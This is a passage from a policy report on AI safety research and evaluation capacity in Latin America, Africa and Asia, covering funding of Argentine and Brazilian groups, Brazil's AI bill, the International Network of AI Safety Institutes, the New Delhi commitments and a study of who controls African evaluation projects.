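The next step is AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), a six-month research scholarship. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martínez Suñé organise it at the university's Institute of Computer Science, where master's students and recent graduates work with established researchers. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving.

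Scholars work 20 hours a week, for a total of roughly 520 hours of research, compared with the 140-hour minimum at Carreras con Impacto. They receive $600 a month plus a computing budget. Six scholars took part in the first round, in the second half of 2025, and the second round has 15 places. Stipends for all 21 would come to $75,600, nearly all of the 2025 grant, so the larger round has probably needed extra money for computing and organisers.

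BAISH lists seven pieces of research by people connected to the hub, all from June to November 2025. Three came from hackathons (short research contests) run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. The others are a master's thesis, two preprints and a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Some of this work bears directly on how to evaluate models:

- RobustCBRN Eval, which won second place in its hackathon, is a toolkit for making tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge more reliable. One of its methods scores a model on completing an answer, which reduces the credit a model can get by eliminating bad options from a list. It also resamples the questions to estimate a margin of error.
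- The NeurIPS workshop paper combines several automated judges and trains the combination to match human preferences more closely.
- One preprint measures how far a person could rely on a model's written reasoning when checking it for danger. It looks at whether the reasoning is faithful to what produced the answer and whether it spells out enough.

None of the seven papers tests a model in Argentine Spanish or a system that an Argentine ministry uses. Sprejer or De Leo worked on six of them, which suggests that the hub's research still depends heavily on its founders. All seven appeared before or as AISAR's first round was finishing, so they are weak evidence of what the scholarship achieves.

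BAISH says it was instrumental in placing five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety jobs at foreign organisations such as Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research. It also helped members get about 20 places on outside fellowships and training programmes. Some of these people may work remotely from Buenos Aires. BAISH says it aims to prepare members for jobs in Argentina or elsewhere, but Argentina has few employers that would pay them to test AI systems. The hub has a sister research organisation, FAIR, at the university, though no university in the region appears to have a technical safety laboratory with its own professors and computing budget.

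BAISH relies on 16 volunteers. It says in its funding appeal that its earlier grants can't be spent on salaries, so its directors have donated the money for a part-time operations manager and some community managers. The hub was seeking $27,000 to fund one and a half posts for six months, or $45,000 for two and a half. Each full-time post would cost $3,000 a month, about a tenth of IFP's estimate for a technical employee at the American government's testing centre. BAISH also lists a $27,000 grant from grantmaking.ai, the same amount as its smaller request, so it may now be able to hire somebody.

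### Two programmes that closed

Two of the region's best-known programmes have closed. One, Condor Camp, was a residential summer programme where Brazilian students discussed existential risks, including those from AI. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2024) records a grant of $652,465, following one of $301,197 in June 2023.

The organisation also worked outside Brazil, holding a camp for 24 people in South Africa in November 2024. Its director, Carmen Csilla Medina, reported that participants went on to found AI safety groups at two universities. About two participants (8 per cent) took part in evaluations for the British institute through a group in Cape Town. The number who saw funding as a barrier to entering the field rose from five before the camp to ten after it. They may have learned at the camp how few paid positions there were.

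The AI Futures Fellowship ran for eight weeks in early 2024 at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited students and early-career researchers from around the world. Each fellow would work on a project with a mentor, who could live anywhere and would receive $1,000 for about an hour a week. The fellowship gave Mexico City a community of visiting researchers, but it was less suited to building a Mexican one because both fellows and mentors could be from other countries.

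Neither programme appears to have given a public reason for closing. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may have contributed, because it removed a large source of money for AI safety groups and made other funders more cautious, although both programmes ran after the collapse and Condor received its largest known grant in 2024. Condor could have failed to renew that grant, or lost people it could not replace. Medina mentions that a colleague left around the time of the South African camp, but does not connect this with the closure.

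### What volunteers can do in a weekend

Interest in the subject has continued since both programmes ended. In June 2026 Apart Research held a hackathon with 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a short research report, and submitted 216 reports in total.

*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that the hackathon there cost only about $3,430 in cash, or $104 for each of the 33 people who came. The organiser, a political scientist, had never been to a hackathon and began preparing six weeks beforehand. Most of the participants had never done AI safety research, yet teams in Bogotá won two of the six prizes. Buenos Aires, which has a much longer record, won none, though three of its seven reports ranked in the top fifth.

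The contest is better evidence about costs than about which city has better researchers, because the numbers are small and the organisers reserved three prizes for Latin America. The $3,430 leaves out the organiser's unpaid time, and five weeks of full-time work at the $3,000 a month that BAISH proposes would have doubled the bill. The organiser considers this time the main constraint, because 179 people had applied and many wanted to continue afterwards, but nobody was employed to run the group.

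Mexico's two sites, in Mérida and Guadalajara, cost even less, at about $35 per person, because universities and a Jalisco state innovation centre lent their premises. AI Safety México reports that 65 people attended and that none had previously published AI safety research. Several of their 19 projects dealt with regional Spanish. Participants can write a set of slang questions and try them on a model in a weekend, but checking the questions with enough speakers and repeating the test on later models takes a permanent team.

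### Dependence on American donors

Most of the money for these groups comes from abroad, and Coefficient Giving has been the main donor. Its safety grants in the region total about $1.04 million, so an estimate of about $800,000 is too low. Two grants for Condor, a programme that no longer exists, make up $953,662 of the total, or more than nine-tenths. AISAR received $77,000 and BAISH received $12,500.

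A group that depends on one Californian donor could close if that donor changed its priorities. BAISH has reduced this risk a little with small grants from BlueDot, grantmaking.ai and Kairos, another AI safety organisation. Latin America's national science councils fund AI research in general but have no identifiable programme for safety.

The source of funding can also affect how others see the work. The donor's grants for Condor came from a programme on global catastrophic risks, while public debate in the region is mostly about bias, surveillance, jobs and dependence on foreign technology. A ministry might reasonably suspect that a group funded this way is promoting the funder's agenda. After FTX collapsed, organisers heard of professors in Brazil and Mexico who warned students that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult.

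BAISH's research directions (how models work internally, how to evaluate frontier models, and alignment theory) match the donor's interests, though the researchers may well have chosen them freely. Foreign funding does not rule out local subjects. Teams at the Mexican sites worked on regional slang and state surveillance with support from Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropy. But a group that wanted to audit an Argentine welfare system would probably find fewer donors than one studying frontier models.

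### The design for a Brazilian institute

A public institute could provide salaries and a local mandate. In 2025 the research institute ITS Rio, with support from CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign-policy think tank, proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil. The institute would conduct research, including on how to test systems, develop technical guidelines and protocols, and help Brazilian organisations cooperate with institutes abroad. It would adapt existing methods before inventing its own, to save money.

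The proposal leaves the institute's place in government open. An independent centre, with experts from several sectors on its governing body, would be harder for a single minister or company to capture. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee is a precedent. But public officials would find it difficult to join such a centre formally. A government-run institute would avoid that problem but would find it harder to raise money from outside the state. As a middle course, participants in the consultations suggested building on Inmetro, the national metrology institute, which already checks whether products meet standards and has opened an AI centre.

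CEBRI and ITS Rio want the institute to advise rather than regulate. Congress is already considering a regulator, the data protection authority handles personal data, and Inmetro works on standards, so another body with legal powers could duplicate their work. They also think technical experts are best placed to advise on standards and methods, and that shared governance would make companies and agencies more willing to share information. Most existing safety institutes have no regulatory powers either.

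The drawback of an advisory institute is that its advice can be ignored. The Latin American institutions that received Eticas's audit of the child-welfare system never published it, and an advisory institute could produce many more reports that go unpublished. Microsoft, which partly funded the proposal, sells AI products and so has less to fear from an adviser than from a regulator, but the argument about duplication holds regardless of who funded it.

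The second difficulty is a conflict of interest like the Africa AI Council's. As the word "opportunities" in its name suggests, the institute would help Brazil adopt AI as well as study its dangers. People consulted on the draft wanted it to concentrate on safety and on "red lines", uses that should be off limits, such as mass surveillance and social scoring. More than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government, joined that discussion in March 2025, after a meeting in Paris with more than 40 foreign and Brazilian researchers.

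The institute remains a proposal with no legal mandate or budget. Separately, the Brazilian government's AI strategy allots what appears to be R$40 million, all from the national science fund, to a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI. Brazil's science ministry (MCTI) reported in *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025) that 25 of the strategy's 54 actions had produced results by November 2025 and another 15 had begun. It is unclear whether the centre is among the actions that have produced results, those that have begun, or the rest, and it does not seem to have opened.

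### The delayed AI bill

The regulator that the institute would advise does not have its new powers yet either. Brazil's Senate passed PL 2338, a framework bill on AI, in December 2024. The bill would create a national system of AI governance whose lead authority could audit AI systems and punish violations. It has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since March 2025.

By June, the president of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies had delayed the vote on the AI bill until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, the vote had slipped until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 5 November, the committee was still waiting for its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, to give his opinion, and the Chamber had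 set no date for a vote, according to the official record (cited in The Rio Times, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

Ribeiro spoke about the bill six days later at a conference in Brasília. Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies' own leaders fear they could lose control of the technology. He also called for rules that the authorities can update often, because ordinary legislation cannot keep up. He did not say when his opinion would be ready.

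If the Chamber changed anything, the bill would return to the Senate. Most of the Senate's version would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if the Chamber had approved it unchanged in early December 2026, most of its duties would not have applied until the end of 2028.

The executive has sent Congress a second bill setting out how the governance system would work. IAB Nacional's *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2026) explains that the bill would create a Brazilian council for AI and define its members and duties. The data protection authority, now a full regulatory agency, would lead the system. Its staff already know how to investigate companies' use of personal data, but testing a chatbot for dangerous medical advice would need other specialists.

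### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT, a large regional project, has had little to do with safety testing so far. It is an open language model that Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates with partners across Latin America. They trained it on regional texts in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages to give the region a model that represents it better and that it controls. The Development Bank of Latin America and Amazon's cloud business have supported it. Its developers do not appear to have published a systematic safety evaluation, red-teaming results or tests for dangerous abilities.

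That makes it unclear whether the model refuses harmful requests, or whether it refuses them equally well in each language. A model trained on local text may understand Chilean slang better than a foreign model does and still answer a dangerous question phrased in that slang.

Latam-GPT would also be a convenient first model for the region's evaluators to test, because they would not have to ask a company in San Francisco for access. They could use the 699 prompts from the 2025 joint test, or attacks from MiJaBench, a Brazilian red-teaming benchmark in Portuguese and English. At the rating speed assumed earlier, rating each response to the 699 prompts twice, in both Spanish and Portuguese, would take about 93 hours, or less than five weeks of one AISAR scholarship. Quechua or Guaraní would take longer, because the evaluators would first have to find translators and raters who speak the language.

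## How countries gain a place in international testing and rule-making

Latin American governments have no seat in the International Network, so they have no direct say when its members agree on how to test AI models. Governments outside the Network can still nominate experts to scientific panels, speak at the United Nations, host a summit, or press companies to keep promises they made at summits. These options give governments very different amounts of power over the tests themselves.

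### Membership of the International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no published admission rule. Its 2024 mission statement describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", which explains how Kenya could join without an institute. The members said they planned to share information and tools with countries in every region "where appropriate". They did not set out how a country applies, how members vote or what an observer may do.

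Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, called the Network a gathering of separate bodies more than a body in its own right. They proposed three tiers:

- Core members, with established institutes or equivalent bodies, would vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources.
- Associate members, whose work on safety is newer, would join working groups and use some resources, but have no vote.
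- Observers, such as companies, universities and governments with no active programme, would advise on particular projects and have no formal part in decisions.

The Network does not appear to have adopted these tiers. They would give Brazil or Malaysia a way to join, but Kenya, a member without a safety institute, might lose standing because it would probably count as an associate. India has an institute but is not a member. Testing capacity evidently does not determine membership, and a government that wants to join has to persuade the existing members.

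A country that joins as a full member may still not learn of the most serious findings. Adan, Guest and Araujo thought that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence.

Non-members already attend some events. UK AISI reports that industry leaders and civil society organisations joined the members in Seoul in July 2026. A university group from São Paulo could comment at such a meeting, but the members issue the guidance.

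Members can also gain influence by writing papers. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which members published in early 2026, lists the points they agreed on and the questions they had not settled. By July, three members had each written a paper on one of those questions. Singapore wrote about testing finished products, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to do when resources are short.

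The French institute advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. This is good advice for a small team in Nairobi, and Kenyans probably know more than the French about testing with little money. However, Kenya has a seat but no paid staff to write such a paper.

### Expert panels

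The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations named people for the January 2025 edition. The three regions had nine of the 33 places: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa; Brazil, Chile and Mexico in Latin America; and Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore in Southeast Asia. The nominees could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had full discretion over the content.

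Governments have more formal power over who sits on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because the General Assembly chooses its members and each country has one vote. The Assembly chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, according to WashU's *Ottley appointed to UN panel on artificial intelligence* (2026). Members serve for three years.

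The Assembly's rules for the panel call for geographical balance and allow no more than two members of any nationality, which guarantees at least 20 nationalities. They do not reserve seats by region. Members serve as individuals, so a Brazilian member does not represent Brazil.

It is hard to show that the UN panel's wider membership has changed what it notices. The panel drew attention to translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides, a harm that English-speaking experts might easily miss. But *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that the International AI Safety Report also records that models do worse in languages other than English. Both panels review existing evidence, so a member can bring a neglected study from Lagos to governments' attention only if somebody in Lagos had the means to do it.

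### The UN Global Dialogue

Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's digital office said in February 2026 that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 UN member states and draws on the scientific panel's analysis (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva that July, the Pakistani and Costa Rican delegates complained that others write the safety standards and produce the evidence.

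Some southern research groups had sent in more specific requests. According to Digital Futures Lab (2026), in *Issue #32*, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI asked for four things:

- safety infrastructure designed for local conditions instead of Western ones;
- evaluators who are independent of the companies;
- a place for civil society and grassroots groups from the start;
- open attention to the concentration of power and to environmental costs.

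Independent evaluators would do the most for testing but would also cost the most. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). Even if governments pay that much, evaluation will compete with training, computing and data for a share.

The Dialogue gives every country the right to speak, which has some value for governments that no other forum admits. But if each of 193 delegations spoke for three minutes, the statements would take almost ten hours. The Dialogue also cannot make a company open its model to testers. Many of the leading developers operate under the American government, which opposes international control. TIME reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios said in Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

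In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found another international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had first proposed a year earlier. Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African states were among the founders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Latin America thus has at least three founding members in the new organisation and none in the International Network. Founders usually have a better chance of shaping the rules than countries that join later, but this will matter for evaluation only if the organisation takes up testing.

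### The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South. On 19 February the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges by AI companies. The IANS report *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists them as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" and "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

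The official descriptions are short. On usage, the companies are to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" about AI's effects on employment, skills, output and the wider economy. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes that phrase from the Indian ministry. On evaluation, Vaishnaw told the summit that the aim was to "ensure that AI works effectively across languages and across countries". He announced two commitments but read out four, the last three of them variations on multilingual evaluation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

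The Asia Group, a consultancy, adds that the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about usage by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. It says they are also expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which companies describe their own practices. None of these accounts mentions a minimum number of languages, a pass mark or an outside check.

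Lists of the signatories differ. The Asia Group names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage, so the longer list is more likely to be right, though it may still be missing one.

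Neither list includes a Chinese developer, so Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, was overstating when he said that "all models" had committed. TIME noted that China was almost entirely absent from the summit, which took place in the week of Chinese New Year. These pledges do nothing for an evaluator in Jakarta who tests an open Chinese model.

Usage data for individual countries could help evaluators choose what to test, and would be much more useful for this than a worldwide average. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that Kenyans often turn to one of the models for emotional support or companionship. If published figures confirmed this, a team in Nairobi would have good reason to test how chatbots reply to a lonely or suicidal person, in the city's mixed speech as well as in textbook Kiswahili.

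Anthropic has published its own account of what it has done to meet the pledge, last updated in July 2026. It lists six reports on how people use Claude, based on millions of anonymised conversations, and says it has released the underlying dataset. The series began in February 2025, a year before the summit, so the pledge did not prompt it. The company also says it publishes multilingual evaluation results for its models and increasingly uses questions written by native speakers. It does not say which languages these cover or what has changed since the summit. The other companies have until the 2027 summit to publish their usage findings, so any that have not yet done so have not broken the pledge.

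The evaluation pledge is much harder to check, because a company can meet it with weak tests. Bhatia and colleagues, who work for rights groups and universities, cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Health questions translated from English may also omit tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to protect researchers from legal threats when they test models in good faith. They also want evaluators who were not chosen by the companies.

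Such promises are weak. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology firm Cognizant, said in Delhi, "There is no penalty of not being safe." He thinks companies will not give safety enough attention until it appears in their costs.

The commitments also made no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks, TIME observed. At Seoul in 2024, companies had promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, so outsiders could at least check whether those documents appeared. The New Delhi pledges address a long-standing complaint from the Global South about language, but they do nothing for researchers there who worry about catastrophe.

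### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

A day after the companies made their pledges, research organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the same summit. Two of its five founders, Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, are Indian. The others are the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. None of the five is from Southeast Asia. The Asia Group counts 15 institutions at the launch.

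Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the following year:

- benchmarks for multilingual AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project and the Indian organisation Karya;
- a classification of gender-related harms, with the GxD Hub and the Global Center, to support a database of incidents;
- work on public procurement;
- better methods of evaluation, with ITS Rio, starting with effects on labour markets;
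- evaluations of AI tools that give health information to clinicians.

Two speakers at the launch gave examples of problems such work might catch. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a pregnant woman in Malawi who tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken. Translated literally into English, her words mean that she has thrown away water, and a system that interpreted them that way would fail to send her to a clinic. A benchmark could include this example. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub imagined an AI farming adviser that speaks to women in a man's voice. Where violence against women is common and nobody has consulted them, the voice alone could cause harm, and it would take interviews to discover this.

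The procurement project may matter more than its name suggests, because a health ministry can refuse a chatbot that fails in Chichewa without having a seat in the International Network. If several ministries asked for the same test before buying, a company that failed it would risk losing sales, which is the kind of penalty Banifatemi found missing.

In May 2026 the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report, co-chaired by Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. The report is meant to trace how people in the Global South build and use AI, classify the resulting harms, identify where existing safety frameworks fall short, and set out what infrastructure the region needs. Digital Futures Lab hopes to publish the first edition before the Swiss summit. At the launch, Thigo had suggested such a report, along with regional branches and a yearly red-teaming exercise. Aneja replied that the network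 already planned regional hubs.

By early December 2026, the network seems to have published only this announcement and the submission to the Global Dialogue. None of the five projects appears to have published a finished benchmark or evaluation. The network was less than ten months old, and Aneja had given the projects a year.

The network's independence will need watching. Aneja said that India's safety institute would sit on the steering committee, and Singh promised the government's support. Singh also hoped that the network would help companies comply with the New Delhi commitments, which his government had negotiated. The Collective Intelligence Project, a partner on the benchmarks, had already built an Indian evaluation suite called Samiksha with Microsoft, which signed the commitments. Community health workers advised on Samiksha, and a new benchmark needs their knowledge of how patients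 ask questions. Still, the network's judgments on the commitments would be more credible if people with no ties to the signatories made them.

Balaraman Ravindran, one of the founders and head of the centre in Madras, said at the launch, "There is just too many of these initiatives." During the summit he had learned of an African network for capacity building, a Chinese one on AI safety and a UN network of training institutes. He asked how many networks a donor such as the Gates Foundation would want to fund, and feared that each would pursue its own small share of the funding.

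The same few specialists would also have to staff all the networks. Ravindran wanted the networks to coordinate and to choose problems that no country can solve alone. Testing scam messages that gangs in one country send to people in another would qualify, but running the same literacy survey separately in India and Brazil would not. He also hoped that the new network would take a place alongside the world's safety institutes and represent countries that have none, though the International Network has no published procedure for admitting such a group.

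### What a seat has changed

Kenya's membership may have led the institutes to include Kiswahili in their 2025 joint testing exercise, in which Kenya took part. But the institutes also tested Telugu, an Indian language, although India is not a member, so Kiswahili might have been included anyway.

It is just as difficult to tell which country was responsible for a change in a text. In early 2026 the Network's members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. They did not say who proposed this. Kenya and Singapore had good reason to, but so did Japan, South Korea and France, which also want to know how models behave in their own languages. Singapore's paper on testing finished products is a clearer case of a southern member shaping the Network's work, if one counts Singapore as southern. Singapore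 could write it because its institute employs many engineers.

India did more from outside the Network. As host of the summit, it put multilingual evaluation into a document that the heads of the largest American AI companies endorsed on stage. Bhatia and colleagues also credit years of work by language researchers and campaigners. Still, India chose the subject as host. The companies decided what to promise about it, and they promised little.

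Governments have much more control over a text when they write it themselves. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy names four kinds of risk. The risks include bias and job losses, which a European document might also list, as well as electronic waste, data centres' water use and the erosion of African knowledge and identity. The strategy is not binding and has not led to any tests.

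Thigo's remarks are probably the best evidence of what Kenya has not gained from joining the International Network. Fifteen months after it joined, he said that many of the people he knew who evaluate models still worked from the outside, and that researchers in the Global South lacked computing power and red-teaming skills. He also objected that a handful of institutions decide which risks a benchmark measures and what counts as safe.

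## Who controls evaluations: twelve African projects and three joint exercises

Published records offer one way to check Thigo's complaint that a handful of institutions decide what a benchmark measures. Adan and colleagues, in the study that also compared the terms of computing credits, examined who designed, ran and resourced twelve African evaluation projects, and what each institute did in the International Network's three joint testing exercises. The study, published in November 2026, relies on public documents, so it can often show who did a job but seldom why.

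### The four questions

Taking part in an evaluation is different from controlling it. Somebody may translate every test question and still have no say in what counts as a bad answer. To find out how much control an evaluator has, Adan and colleagues ask about four things, whose initials give their framework its name, PAAI:

- Power: who decides what to test and how, and who controls the resources the test runs on?
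- Access: on what terms do evaluators get those resources, for how long, and can the provider take them back?
- Adequacy: is the evaluation rigorous enough, and does it fit the place it claims to describe?
- Independence: can the evaluators choose what to test, run it, publish the results and carry on without anyone else's approval?

Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide which harms it tests for, which tasks it includes and how it is scored. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. A doctor in Kampala who writes a test for a health chatbot but relies on the chatbot's maker for free queries has design authority without infrastructure authority.

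Design authority can also be incomplete. Adan and colleagues distinguish "framework authority" (setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it) from "content authority" (supplying tasks, data or translations under someone else's rules).

Combining the two parts of power gives four arrangements:

| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure |
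|---|---|---|
| Others set the design | Extractive collaboration (Kenya in the 2025 test of AI agents) | Execution without design (the EU AI Office in the same test) |
| The evaluator leads the design | Dependent innovation (AfroBench) | Constrained independence (Lelapa AI) |

In the test of agents, Singapore ran tasks that Kenya supplied, and the EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that Britain designed. The Masakhane network designed AfroBench, a benchmark in 64 African languages, but needed credits from Google and OpenAI to run it. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained a small language model and tested it on processors that Microsoft provided free. Lelapa's independence is "constrained" because limited resources restrict what it can do and for how long.

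The arrangements call for different remedies. Kenya would need a committee seat, rather than more processors, to gain a say in the scoring rules, while AfroBench would need money for its next round of queries.

### How the researchers chose and coded the cases

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluations between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They found over 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable and concern African languages, institutions, users or settings. Its documents also had to contain answers to at least two of the four questions. This method favours teams that publish papers and would have missed, for example, a bank in Lagos that tested its chatbot privately.

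Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They explain each label but don't report how often they disagreed at first, so it is hard to tell which labels were close calls. Two of the study's seven authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand, which helped produce one of the two projects rated highest for independence. Nothing suggests that this affected the rating, but outside coders would have been better.

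For the joint exercises, the researchers made 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise. Ten cover the November 2024 pilot, ten cover the February 2025 multilingual and cybersecurity exercise, and nine cover the July 2025 exercise on agents, which the United States did not join. The leaders of the pilot did not name the other members who contributed, so seven records contain no known role, and the findings depend on the other 22.

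### The twelve projects

Four projects were extractive, five were dependent and three had constrained independence.

| Arrangement | Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Multilingual joint exercise | External | External | None |
| Extractive | Joint exercise on agents | Partly Kenyan | External | Minimal |
| Extractive | Georgia Tech and Google study of medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
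| Extractive | Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | External | External | Not assessed |
| Dependent | Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Dependent | AfroBench | African-led | External | Partial |
| Dependent | IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Dependent | Kenyan critique of OpenAI's HealthBench | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
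| Dependent | Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Constrained | Lelapa AI's language model | African-led | Partly African-led | Partial |
| Constrained | Sunbird AI's speech study | African-led | African-led | High |
| Constrained | SAfriSenti, which classifies the sentiment of tweets | African-led | African-led | High |

Teams that controlled only the design of their evaluations had at most partial independence. Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, the only projects with a high rating, controlled both the design and the infrastructure. SAfriSenti's team did this with university computers, some paid cloud services, volunteer raters and no dedicated funding.

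The Barcelona study is good evidence that a lack of hardware is not always the obstacle. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans from 120 patients, and the study credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting the images. The Spanish team did all the training and analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. According to Adan and colleagues, the African sites lacked the combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority to do that work themselves.

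The Georgia Tech and Google study had no authors from African institutions, which is evidence that outsiders evaluate AI for African settings without African colleagues. But "extractive collaboration" is a strange name for it, because its researchers took information about herbal remedies from published papers and World Health Organization guidelines, and a great deal of ordinary research also draws on published work.

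None of the twelve teams reports access to a model before its release or to a closed model's internals. Their results therefore came too late to influence a company's release decision, though a ministry choosing a product could still use them.

### Kenya: from rating answers to writing tasks

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in the month Kenya joined the Network. They tested one large open model on three benchmarks. The American institute ran a test in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but the records show no African role in analysing the results.

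In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, wrote the guide for raters and built the calculator that turned their labels into scores. Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili section of the report. Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence in this exercise as "none" because the country did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test.

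That rating is somewhat harsh. Vij and colleagues say the institutes refined their definitions of safety in discussions, so the Kenyan raters may have had some influence over the rules. Singapore also put the questions and metrics on Moonshot's public code repository, and anyone can download the two open models it tested, so Kenya didn't need special permission to repeat the test. The four hours of computing estimated earlier for one language would cost roughly $350 even at the top Google price that Dias quotes. Finding an engineer to run the test may have been harder than paying for it.

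In the July 2025 exercise on agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools an agent would use to attempt them. Such a task could ask an agent to write to customers in a bank's name and collect their PINs, using an email tool that sends nothing.

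*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 fraud tasks, so Kenya wrote about one in eight. Adan and colleagues say France was the only other non-lead member to contribute new tasks, but the tasks listed as France's came from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. Kenya's may therefore be the only tasks that a member wrote specially for the exercise.

Kenyan staff also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, rated the results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, supplied the guides for raters and led the analysis. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea contributed substantially to the design without leading the exercise, and Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running models. Adan and colleagues therefore raise Kenya's independence only from "none" to "minimal".

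Kenya had gained authority over the content of the tests but little over the framework. Under the shared rules, an agent failed if it completed even part of a harmful task. If the Kenyan team had thought that drafting a phishing message was much less serious than sending one, it could have argued for a different score, but the records don't show that it had the power to set one.

Adan and colleagues connect this to what the researcher M.-T. Png in 2022 called the "paradox of participation": organisers formally include people from the Global South in AI governance but leave them out of decisions about resources and priorities. Readers who see Kenya's name on a report may wrongly assume that Kenyans approved the whole test, when they wrote some tasks and rated answers in one language. Still, Kenya's role grew within five months, so the paradox describes its position in 2025 better than it predicts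 its future.

Kenya's lack of control over scoring may have had practical consequences. In the exercise on agents, automated judges disagreed with human raters most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the judges, but don't claim that this caused the errors. The multilingual exercise is a reason to be cautious about that explanation, because the judge there disagreed with raters most often in Japanese, even though Japan helped lead the exercise.

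The study also describes Kenya as having an AI safety institute with a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. This overstates Kenya's progress, since the government's draft policy still only proposes an institute. However, the same four people seem to have represented Kenya in both 2025 exercises, which gave it some continuity.

### Canada and the explanation by poverty

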